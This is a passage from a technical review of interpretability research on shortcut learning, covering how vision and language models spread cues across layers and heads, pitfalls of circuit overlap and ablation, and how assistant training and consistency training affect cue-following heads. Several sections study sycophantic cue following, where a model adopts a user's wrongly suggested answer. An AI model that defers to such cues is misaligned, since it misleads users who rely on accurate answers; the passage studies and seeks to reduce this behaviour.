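The most direct evidence that a shortcut can be spread over many components comes from vision models. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained networks on two versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the cued version, a handwritten digit in the corner almost always indicates the class. In the clean version, the digit is random. They then built hybrids by taking some blocks of layers from a network trained on one version and training the other blocks around them on the other version.

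Let $E$ be the error rate on clean test images. For a set of blocks $B$, they measure

$$\text{enc}_B = \frac{E_{\text{cued}} - E_{B\text{ clean}}}{E_{\text{cued}} - E_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{fgt}_B = \frac{E_{B\text{ cued}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{cued}} - E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The first number, encoding, is the share of the extra error that disappears when $B$ comes from the clean model and the rest of the model trains on cued data. The second, forgetting, is the share that appears when $B$ comes from the cued model and the rest trains on clean data.

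One of their networks was DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, whose error rose from 3.4% to 17.5% with the cued data. They divided it into an input layer, four groups of transformer layers and a final linear layer that picks the class. Putting a single clean group into the cued model removed between 25% and 49% of the extra error. The figures for the four groups add up to 151%, which is possible because the groups depend on one another. If a signal had to pass through two groups in turn, for example, replacing either would remove all of it, and the total would be 200%. Putting a single cued group into a clean model never produced more than 1% of the extra error. So the shortcut depends partly on several groups, and no single group is enough to produce it.

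To see where the shortcut arises, Tsoy and Konstantinov also added blocks one at a time, starting from the input. The table shows how much each added block of DeiT-Ti contributed for three cues: the digit, the background behind a bird, and a person's gender when the task is to recognise blond hair.

| | Input layer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
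| Encoding, digit | 1% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Encoding, background | 1% | 19% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Encoding, gender | 2% | 5% | 9% | 19% | 59% | 7% |
| Forgetting, digit | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 81% |
| Forgetting, background | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 23% | 69% |
| Forgetting, gender | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 11% | 85% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this as early layers encoding the cue and later layers forgetting the real features. That fits the digit well, but the model encodes gender mostly in the last group of transformer layers, presumably because gender takes more processing to recognise. Across all their networks, the dataset and the architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happens, so a researcher who has located one cue can't assume another will be at the same depth.

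The figures for the digit imply that training only the final layer on clean data removes about 80% of the extra error and lowers the error rate to around 6%. The earlier layers must therefore still contain most of the information about the real object, and the final layer makes little use of it. This makes "forgetting" a slightly misleading word for what happens in the final layer, too.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, compared individual neurons in convolutional networks and vision transformers. One of their datasets consists of photographs of skin lesions, in which a coloured calibration patch appears next to many benign lesions but no malignant ones. For each neuron $i$ in the last layer before the classifier, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that influence it, kept the strongest regions $b_{ij}$ in each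 image $j$, and measured how much of this area falls on the patch $m_j$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|b_{ij} \cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}.$$

In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8, so some neurons focused almost entirely on the patch. In the transformer ViT-B/16, the average was only 0.23, and Le and colleagues found no clear group of neurons devoted to the patch. Yet the transformer relied on the patch even more, recognising 16% of the malignant lesions that had a patch, compared with 37% for ResNet-18.

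The scores are weak evidence that the transformer spreads the cue over more neurons. By the last layer, attention has moved information between regions of the image, so a neuron may respond to the patch while its heatmap highlights skin. Le and colleagues ablated neurons in ResNet-18 but not in the transformer. In ResNet-18, disconnecting every neuron with a score above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%, so most of the shortcut survived without the neurons that visibly focus on the cue.

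### An ablation that changed nothing in particular

A failed ablation can also have a simpler explanation than redundancy. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in ViT-Base/16 that attends to text in the corner of chest X-rays, such as hospital labels. It attended more to the corner than to the lungs in 123 of 200 images. When they erased the text and filled the gap with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 images and stayed the same in the other 77.

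They then switched off this head and two others in a version of the model fine-tuned to make diagnoses from chest X-rays. The predicted diagnosis changed for 9.8% of the images in which the first head had attended to the corner and 11.7% of the rest. If the three heads carried a shortcut based on the text, the first figure should have been clearly higher. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the signal and make up for the loss.

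Alternatively, the classifier may not use the text at all. The study measured how erasing the text changed the head's attention, but not whether it changed the diagnosis. It also first found the head in a model trained on everyday photographs. That model could not have learned that hospital labels go with certain diseases. The head seems to respond to contrast, since high contrast in the corner predicted where it would attend. The study included the other two heads because their attention is concentrated, not because it falls on text.

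Comparing diagnoses with and without the text would distinguish these explanations. If erasing the text changed many diagnoses, and still did so with the three heads switched off, other components would have to carry the cue. There would be no shortcut to locate if erasing the text changed few diagnoses.

### How far vision results apply to language

Vision transformers and language models are both built from attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream. The DeiT results therefore show that this architecture can distribute a shortcut across layers, but not how often language models do so.

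The vision results may not carry over to language models, partly because a background covers most of an image, so many positions contain it from the start, whereas an actor's name occupies a token or two. The results are probably a better guide to cues such as capital letters or word overlap, which also have no single location in a text. The final layer differs too. An image classifier learns this layer for its task, while a language model usually answers through the output vectors it already uses for every other text. The finding that most forgetting happens in the final layer therefore has no obvious counterpart in a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. Finally, Tsoy and Konstantinov compare groups of layers, and a shortcut that needs all four groups could still depend on only one or two heads in each.

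### Different circuits that do the same thing

Evidence from language models suggests that low overlap between two circuits is often an artefact of the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a simple copying task. The model receives a series of unrelated words, followed by the first five again, and has to predict the sixth word of the series. The task stays the same across five conditions, four that each use words from a different frequency band, from rare to common, and one that mixes them. For each condition, the researchers ran the search on three separate samples in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

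The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and cuts each one whose removal hardly changes the output. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either is enough. Removing the first hardly changes the output, so ACDC cuts it. The second is now needed, so it stays. If small differences in the data make ACDC cut the second connection instead, the resulting circuit looks different although the model hasn't changed.

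Shortcuts often seem to be spread over many components. In the largest model, circuits from two samples of the *same* band had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.39, yet a circuit found on one sample kept 99% to 102% of its usual accuracy on another sample from its band. Circuits for different bands overlapped almost as much, by 0.37 on average, so their low overlap is weak evidence that rare and common words have largely separate mechanisms.

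The researchers then took the core of connections common to all five conditions and added the rest of one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, compared with 1 point for random connections. If the added connections were specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less on the other bands. The researchers describe these connections as unique to one band, but they appear to have added everything in the band's circuit outside the core, because the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model.

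A control experiment tested the same procedure on models with separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer memorised in training, depending on the first token. They kept the six models in which switching off attention heads damaged only copying and switching off MLPs damaged only recall. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer of −0.06. The method can therefore detect a real difference between mechanisms, and that difference is much clearer in transfer than in overlap.

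Differences in circuit size may also explain why transfer sometimes works in only one direction. In the largest model on the copying task, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, so they contained more of the components needed for either frequency band. Researchers should therefore compare component lists of equal length before concluding from one-way transfer that one cue's mechanism contains another's.

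None of this is directly about shortcuts, and one would expect copying to use a single mechanism. Two cues may well have separate mechanisms, but little overlap between two short lists of heads doesn't establish that.

### When zeroing and resampling disagree

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that matter for questions such as whether a country's capital is Paris or Stockholm. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the same chosen neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these 12 neurons are a shared set for recalling capitals.

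Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on *other* capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The reason is that these activations barely depend on the question. One can write a neuron's activation on a prompt $x$ as

$$a(x) = c + \delta(x),$$

where $c$ is its average and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies. Zeroing removes both parts, but resampling only exchanges one $\delta$ for another. Here the typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from the neuron's average by 0.12, so almost all of it was constant. The model needs that constant to answer properly, but it contains nothing about Paris.

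A transfer test with zero ablation can therefore succeed because two datasets depend on the same constant. A comparison with random neurons won't reveal this, since they don't supply the constant. The experiments on misleading cues avoid the problem by resetting a head to its output on the same question without the cue, which leaves the constant in place.

The choice of ablation doesn't always matter this much. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 with those from zeroing. Yavuz's neurons may therefore be an unusual case, but the only way to tell whether a given result depends this much on the kind of ablation is to repeat the experiment with a second kind.

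In another experiment, Yavuz tested three small models on questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" The models then ranked the intermediate name above the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases, which never happened when Yavuz used 12 random neurons instead. Unlike the neurons for capitals, the selected neurons had little effect on other questions of the same type.

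Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. If two researchers had each reported a different one of these subsets, their lists would not have overlapped.

Whether such alternatives exist depends on how confident the model is. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. (Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.) Suppose, for example, that four neurons each shift the answer by 1.2 logits. If the correct answer leads by 2, any two of them are enough to change it, so there are two separate pairs that can do so. If it leads by 4, all four are necessary. The neurons have the same effect in both cases, but counting changed answers makes them look interchangeable when the lead is 2 and indispensable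 when it is 4. Shortcut studies that count changed answers have the same problem, because the wrong option's lead varies between items.

### Backup heads and self-repair

In the cases above, the alternative routes are already active when the model runs normally, but some components contribute only after another has failed. A study of how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name found backup heads that take over when the main heads are switched off. More generally, later layers can partly compensate for a loss in earlier ones, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect.

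Backup heads are a problem when comparing lists, because a ranking made on the intact model can miss them. Removing a backup head changes little while the main head still works. To find backup heads, researchers have to remove the main heads first and then rank the remaining ones again. They can also calculate each head's direct contribution to the answer before and after the removal. If a head then contributes more toward the answer the cue favors, it has partly replaced the removed heads.

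Self-repair can also hide a real effect when researchers only count answers. Suppose a cue favours the wrong option by 3 logits, all through one head, and the right option would otherwise lead by 2. The wrong option then leads by 1. If later layers replace 70% of the head's contribution when it is removed, as in the estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the cue still favours the wrong option by 2.1 logits, and that option wins by 0.1. Removing the head has cut the cue's effect by 30%, which would show in the logits but not in the number of flipped answers.

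### Components that every task needs

High overlap can be as misleading as low overlap. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored the components on each example, kept the top 10%, and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples. With one scoring method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two scoring methods applied to the *same* task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. The measured overlap therefore depends at least as much on how researchers look for a circuit as on what the model is doing.

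Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components in all six circuits were MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, as heads in many models do by default when they find nothing relevant. The other two attend to relevant tokens whatever the task.

MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the Gemma-2 models, which forces a high overlap. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 such blocks, so two circuits that each consist of 20 of them must share at least 14. Their Jaccard index is then at least $14/26 = 0.54$, even if the circuits differ as much as possible. A high overlap measured over whole layers may therefore be very weak evidence about the tasks.

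Spreading a shortcut over many components weakens claims of sharing based on whole layers more than claims based on heads, which are far more numerous. The studies of misleading cues ranked only heads and found much more overlap than chance would produce. But if some heads serve every task, a better baseline than chance is the overlap with heads selected on an unrelated task, such as addition.

Circuits of single neurons, unlike circuits of heads and MLP blocks, hardly overlapped between tasks, except for the easy and hard versions of the same science test. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's, depending on the scoring method. But the neurons also varied from one example to the next. A task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP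 blocks. So two datasets with the same shortcut could easily yield different neurons, just as two examples from one dataset do. Features from sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into more interpretable parts, had nearly the same drawback in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

### A necessary head whose signal doesn't move

Suppose a head passes every test so far: removing it damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its output repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined whether such a head's output would mean the same thing in another prompt. This test moves the head's content as well as the intervention, whereas choosing heads on one dataset and resetting them on another moves only the intervention.

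The clearest case comes from Qwen2.5-7B on questions about adding and subtracting times. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.9, but by at most 0.5 on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head on the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. This head might signal which operation to perform.

Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.21. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it even more, by 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry something general about the prompt rather than the choice between addition and subtraction.

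Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads, in three models, whose damage could be repaired at the prompt, but copying their outputs did not transfer the operation in any of the eight cases. In three, copying from a control prompt had about as much effect. In the other five, the copied output had almost no effect or worked in the wrong direction. For a shortcut, the corresponding control would be to copy a head's output between two prompts that both lack a cue. If this changed the answer as much as copying from a prompt with a cue, the head's output would not be specific to the cue.

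A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the information, though. Some outputs may refer to a place in their own prompt, as those of the opinion heads in Llama seem to, and would lose their meaning in another prompt. The method's sensitivity is also uncertain. A direction known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore claims only that the other three tests don't establish a movable signal for the operation, not that the models have none.

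Another experiment suggests that such a signal may depend on the training run. Quirke trained three copies of a tiny transformer, with different random seeds, to add and subtract. All three learned both operations perfectly, but only one developed a compact signal at the cue that researchers could move between prompts. In that model, inserting the signal's direction changed the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The small transformers in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also varied. Seven of ten learned both rules, but one of those seven didn't separate them into heads and MLPs. Three or ten toy models can't show how common such variation is in large models. But when two models fine-tuned on different datasets rely on different heads, part of the difference could come from the seed. Training several models on each dataset would show how much.

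### How to read overlap and failed ablations

Each of these results has a possible explanation unrelated to whether two settings share a shortcut, but a further test can usually rule that explanation out.

| Result | Other explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low overlap between two lists | The search chose between interchangeable components | Repeat the search on new samples from one setting, then alter each list in the other setting |
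| High overlap | Every task needs these components | Measure the overlap with an unrelated task, and ablate the shared components on that task |
| An ablation has no effect | The model doesn't use the cue, or other components carry or restore the signal | Remove the cue itself, measure logits as well as answers, then ablate larger groups |

In Llama, the heads for a stated opinion overlapped much less with the heads for a vague doubt than with the heads for the same opinion stated in other ways, so noise in the ranking probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two cues. Resetting the opinion heads when the user only expresses doubt would show how much of the effect the cues still share.

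## Does further training remove the responsible components?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to make it a useful assistant. In the models that researchers have checked, the heads that carry misleading cues existed before this further training, which mostly changed how much they affect the answer. If the further training had created the heads, still more training might have removed them.

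### Where the cue-following heads come from

Gupta and colleagues found that an assistant's tendency to follow cues in conversation doesn't come from changes to the query and output weights of six heads that carry several kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. They copied these weights from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which has learned only to predict text, into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an assistant built on it. Tulu gave the cued answer to 80% of the test prompts before the change and 81% to 82% after it. The experiment tested, for these heads, the common explanation that developers train sycophancy in by accident because human raters often prefer answers that agree with them.

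The copied heads still receive their input from the assistant's other layers, so training could have changed what reaches them. Copying the assistant's first 12 layers into the base model raised its rate of cued answers from 21% to 90%. But its accuracy without a cue also rose, from 3% to 72%, so these layers may mainly enable the model to answer questions in chat format at all.

The format also distorts comparisons between base models and assistants. In chat format, the Llama base model never followed the cue on 40 questions that it and Meta's assistant both answered correctly without one, while the assistant followed it on 48%. In plain text, which both can read, the base model followed the cue on 75% of such questions and the assistant on 58%. Across six pairs of models in plain text, assistant training significantly lowered cue-following in four and raised it in one, OLMo-2-7B, from 33%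 to 43%. (That increase wasn't significant when the researchers scored generated text instead of letter probabilities.)

Very little training can make a base model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading cues. The fine-tuned model gave the cued answer to 86% to 94% of the test prompts, at least as often as Tulu, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads they had found in Meta's assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips to the cued answer, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. Even 200 coding examples raised the rate of cued answers to between 81% and 91%. This training took only 50 update steps and never rewarded agreement with a cue, so it more plausibly activated existing heads than built new ones.

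Some of the effect appears without any further training. When eight generic exchanges formatted as a conversation preceded the question, the base model followed the cue on 19 of 41 items. When the same text had no chat roles, the model followed the cue on none. This comparison was not planned, and the 41 items come from only 11 distinct questions.

### What the reinforcement learning stage changes

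The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 released checkpoints from successive stages of training. One stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For each checkpoint, Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option X:

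$$S = p(X \mid \text{cue}) - p(X \mid \text{no cue}).$$

Susceptibility rose from DPO to the final stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' confidence without a cue didn't reliably fall, so lower confidence alone doesn't explain the increases. This stage doesn't reward human approval, so raters' preference for agreement is an unlikely direct cause. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, but reinforcement learning changed its weights 45 times less than the 8B model's. The result also depends on the training recipe. Meta's assistant, built on the same base as Tulu-3-8B, was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tulu checkpoint.

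To locate the change, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other one produced on the same prompt. They did this in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a reader head, and measured how far the swap moved a checkpoint towards the other's susceptibility:

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}}.$$

For example, if the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the final checkpoint has 0.37, a swap that raises the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.35 gives $M = 0.05/0.07 = 0.71$. For suggested answers, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, in both directions.

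The first control failed in Tulu. The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers should move susceptibility more than twice as much as any control set, but random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer head (L17.H24), moved it by 63% to 74% of the difference. They then drew 20 new random sets per model that avoided the middle layers and the layers with readers or writers. All had an $M$ between −0.3 and 0.3, which met the rule for the second test.

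The second set of controls shows that the effect depends on which six layers are swapped. It doesn't show that the middle layers alone account for the change, since swapping only layer 17 in Tulu gave an $M$ of 0.64 to 0.68. L17.H24 also transmits good evidence, so reinforcement learning may partly have changed how the model selects any option, not just how it treats cues.

The middle layers already affected susceptibility in the base model. When the researchers increased those layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal strength, susceptibility rose from 0.05 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing route.

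### Training a model to ignore the cue

Training can also aim directly at the problem. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue. In October 2026, the same three researchers compared four versions of it in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*:

- BCT trains the model on prompts with a cue, using its own answers without the cue as targets.
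- ACT pulls the residual stream on the cued prompt towards its values on the uncued prompt.
- AttCT does the same with attention patterns.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions whose only type of cue was a suggested answer. The table shows how often a wrong cue flipped a correct answer after this training, both for suggested answers and on average for five other cue types. The last column shows how many of the remaining flips the researchers reversed by resetting the cue-following heads (seven in Gemma and three in Llama).

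| Model and training | Trained cue | Five other cues | Remaining flips reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 54.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 84.3% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 91.0% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 42.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 42.1% | 59.8% |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
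| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 34.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 18.8% | 80.8% |

Random heads reversed at most 12% of the flips, so the same heads still carry most of the remaining errors. But this test covers only cases where training failed, and most of those involve the other five cue types. After RMCT, for example, the patching experiment found only five flips from the trained cue in Llama. The trained cue may therefore hardly reach these heads any more, while other cues still do.

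An experiment with the weights supports this explanation for ACT and AttCT. The researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. Each of the two blocks before the cue-following heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement on its own. The block containing these heads reproduced 11% to 38%, and the layers after it at most 8%. As with the groups of layers in DeiT-Ti, the shares can add up to more than 100%. BCT gave a similar result in Gemma, but in Llama the last layers also reproduced 25% of BCT's improvement. The experiment can't locate RMCT's improvement because RMCT also changes MLP and output weights.

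Improvement on other cue types is uneven. BCT made both models more likely to follow an irrelevant argument for the wrong option, raising the rate in Llama from 51% to 74%. RMCT's strong results in Gemma come partly from the trained model's tendency to answer D, which it chose for 54% of the questions without a cue. This tendency makes the model appear to resist cues for any other letter. In Llama, RMCT transferred best even after the researchers adjusted for the model's bias toward certain letters.

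The improvement also depends on where the cue appears. In training, the cue always came before the question. At that position, ACT and AttCT removed more than 90% of cue-following in both models, but at the end of the prompt they removed less than 10%. Among cues that the original Llama model followed about equally often, ACT still removed 82% of cue-following when the cue came before the answer options and only 17% when it came after them, so stronger cues at the end don't explain the gap. RMCT in Llama depended less on position. It removed 97% of cue-following at the start and 62% at the end.

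A possible reason is that Gemma and Llama are causal models, so a cue can change the vectors at the options only if it comes before them. If training mainly reduces the cue's effect on the vectors at the question and options, it won't help much when the cue comes last. Varying the cue's position during BCT made the training also work for cues at the end of the prompt, although in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

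Correct cues lost their influence too. On questions that Llama answered wrongly without a cue, ACT cut the rate of following a correct cue from 66% to 18%, and the rate of following a wrong cue from 57% to 15%. This isn't surprising, because each method's training objective is lowest when the model ignores the cue, and the cue was wrong in 80% of the training questions. A version of BCT that used the correct labels did little better. In Gemma, it preserved more of the benefit of correct cues, but also more of the harm from wrong ones.

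Further fine-tuning tests whether the old behaviour returns easily if the heads remain. After 125 steps on ordinary instructions, cue-following rose in every trained model, but it also rose in the original models. In Llama, ACT lost 62% of its improvement. Subtracting the original model's increase reduced that loss to 16%, which was within the variation between training runs. After the same subtraction, there was no clear relapse for any method in Gemma.

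### Names that Laya still reads

Laya, which chooses between options that each have a name and a description, also kept reading the names after training had taught it to follow the descriptions. Khan and colleagues added copies of 30% of its multiple-choice training questions, with the names replaced by letters, numbers or random strings, or moved to another option's description. In the swap test, name-following fell from 59% to 11%, while accuracy with the original names stayed about the same.

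The moved names were responsible for the improvement. Laya followed the name in 7% of cases after training with only those copies, but still did so in 52% after training with only neutral replacements. Training penalises a model for relying on informative names when a question contains a misplaced name, but not when its names are neutral. Misplaced names therefore work much like the counterexamples that helped Chou and Hoang's tiny transformers stop using their shortcut.

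Khan and colleagues then blocked attention from each option's marker to its description in layers 14 to 17. Name-following rose from 11% to 56% on their smaller sample of questions. In a second model, trained on only two of the four question types, it rose from 16% to 58%. Without blocking, the versions trained on ordinary names followed the name in 67% and 64% of cases. The randomised versions can therefore still use the names to answer.

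According to Khan and colleagues, the description now outweighs the name. But the model could also have learned to give names little weight whenever a description is available and to use them only as a fallback. Under either explanation, blocking the description would restore the effect of the names. If the name's influence were unchanged and the description's had simply grown, removing the heads that read the name should change the scores as much as before. Khan and colleagues note that the randomised versions have only a small name effect to measure, which suggests that the name's own influence weakened too. Some of it remains, since blocking attention to the names reduced name-following further, from 11% to 5% in the first model and from 16% to 8% in the second.

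The change involves more than one part of the network. Khan and colleagues copied layers from a randomised version of the network into the ordinary version (a procedure called grafting) and tested the result on the hardware and sentiment questions.

| Layers copied | Name-following, first pair | Name-following, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 66.9% |
| 0 to 13 | 35.0% | 58.1% |
| 14 to 27 | 35.6% | 48.1% |
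| Whole model | 14.4% | 25.0% |

In the first pair, either half of the encoder produces about two thirds of the full reduction. In the second, the early half produces 21% and the late half 45%. Layers other than those where the markers read the names therefore also matter to the improvement.

The second pair never trained on hardware or sentiment questions, so it also shows how randomising the names affects unfamiliar options. Randomising cut name-following from 54% to 9% on the question types used in training, a reduction of 83%, and from 68% to 27% on the two new types, a reduction of 60%.

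### Do shortcut models occupy a separate region?

Earlier research compared whole models instead of components. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied BERT models that differed only in the order of their training data and the starting weights of the final classifier. Some relied heavily on word overlap when tested on HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built to expose this shortcut, while others did much better.

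Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two models, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in different proportions and measured the loss $L$ on ordinary MNLI examples. The barrier between the models is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of their own losses:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\bigl[L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\bigr].$$

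If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and an equal mixture of their weights has a loss of 0.6, the barrier between them is at least 0.2. Barriers were low among models that relied on word overlap, and also among models that did well on these items. Barriers between the two groups were much higher, so the groups seem to lie in separate regions of weight space.

The better group also tended to use a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. Models in the word-overlap group did better on the test of this assumption. Moving a model from one region to the other could therefore replace one shortcut with another.

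Juneja and colleagues followed models during fine-tuning on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases, to see whether longer training moves a model from one group to the other. Some shortcut models near the boundary drifted towards the other group, but those near the centre of their own group moved further into it. Further training on the same data may therefore not be enough to stop a model using a shortcut.

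A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions doesn't prove that training can't get from one to the other, because a curved path may avoid the barrier. Different training data may also create such a path. The released version of Laya followed the name in 53% of cases, and fine-tuning it with randomised names reduced this to 11%. This fine-tuning may not have crossed a barrier, since the two solutions could lie in one region. Mixing the weights of the ordinary and randomised versions and measuring the loss would test whether they do.

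### Deleting the mechanism, feeding it less or outvoting it

Training can stop a cue from changing the answer in at least three ways. It can remove the heads' response to cues, weaken the signal that one cue sends to them, or strengthen the competing evidence. All three can look the same when researchers test only the trained cue, but they have different consequences for a new cue.

Suppose a cue adds 3 logits to the wrong option through a set of shared heads. The rest of the prompt favours the right option by 2 logits on a clear question and by 1 on a doubtful one. Training could remove the heads' contribution entirely, reduce the trained cue's contribution to 1 logit, or double the support for the right option. The table shows the wrong option's lead in logits. The model makes the error when this lead is positive.

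| Change | Trained cue, clear question | New cue, clear question | New cue, doubtful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Delete the response | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Feed it less | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Outvote it | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If further training removes the responsible attention heads, it protects the model against every cue that depends on them. If it instead weakens the signal those heads receive from earlier layers, it protects against a new cue only if the earlier layers weaken that cue's signal too. If the heads keep working but other evidence outweighs their output, the protection extends to new cues as long as that evidence is strong enough. Errors should therefore return when the answer is uncertain or the cue is unusually strong.

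ACT and AttCT fit the second case best. In Llama, they made the model follow the trained cue less than half as much, but reduced its following of the other cues by only 23% and 17%, even though the heads can carry several cue types. Laya is closer to the third case, though the name's effect also weakens somewhat. Its descriptions may compete less well with the name when the options are unfamiliar, which would explain why more name-following remains there.

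A more direct test would use a cued prompt that the model answers correctly only after consistency training. Researchers would run the original model on that prompt, record its residual stream just before the shared heads, and insert it at the same point in the trained model. If the error returned, the heads would still respond to the cue, and training would have worked by reducing the cue signal that reaches them. If it didn't, training would have changed the heads themselves or later components.

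## Can an edit remove the shortcut without other damage?

If the same few components carry a shortcut at every position, in every dataset and for every similar cue, a developer could fix every case with one edit. Some results support this. Switching off a few late heads in GPT-2 removed 80% of the effect of actors' names, and the neurons that Zhu and colleagues found using one leaked maths benchmark worked about equally well on two others. But a component that carries many cues may also have a useful function. For example, the strongest cue-following heads in Llama and OLMo-2-7B also pass on good evidence.

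An edit therefore has to remove the cue's harmful effect while preserving the useful effects of the same components. This is possible only if the harmful and useful effects differ in something the edit can act on, such as the heads that carry them, the directions they use or the tokens they come from.

### Turning down attention to a cue

Gupta and colleagues tried an edit that acts on tokens. In every head and layer, they multiplied the attention that later positions give to the cue by a factor $\lambda$, then rescaled the weights so that they again summed to one. If the cue had received a share $w$ of a head's attention, its new share is

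$$w' = \frac{\lambda w}{1 - w + \lambda w}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a share of 50% becomes 9%.

When the user wrongly suggested option X, Gemma-2-2b chose X on 84% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a suggestion. Scaling with $\lambda = 0.1$ reduced the 84% to 31%. On 60 questions with a correct suggestion, the scaling lowered accuracy from 98% to 67%, and accuracy was 57% when the model couldn't attend to the suggestion at all. The scaling therefore removed about three quarters of both the added errors and the help from correct suggestions.

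The scaling's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often users' suggestions are correct. Per 100 wrong suggestions, it prevents at most 53 errors, since some of the answers it changes may still be wrong. Per 100 correct suggestions, it leads to 31 fewer correct answers. If more than about 63% of suggestions are correct, the scaling lowers overall accuracy.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the same scaling removed 85% of the added errors and 60% of the help. That looks more selective than in Gemma, but with only 40 questions per condition, the difference could be noise.

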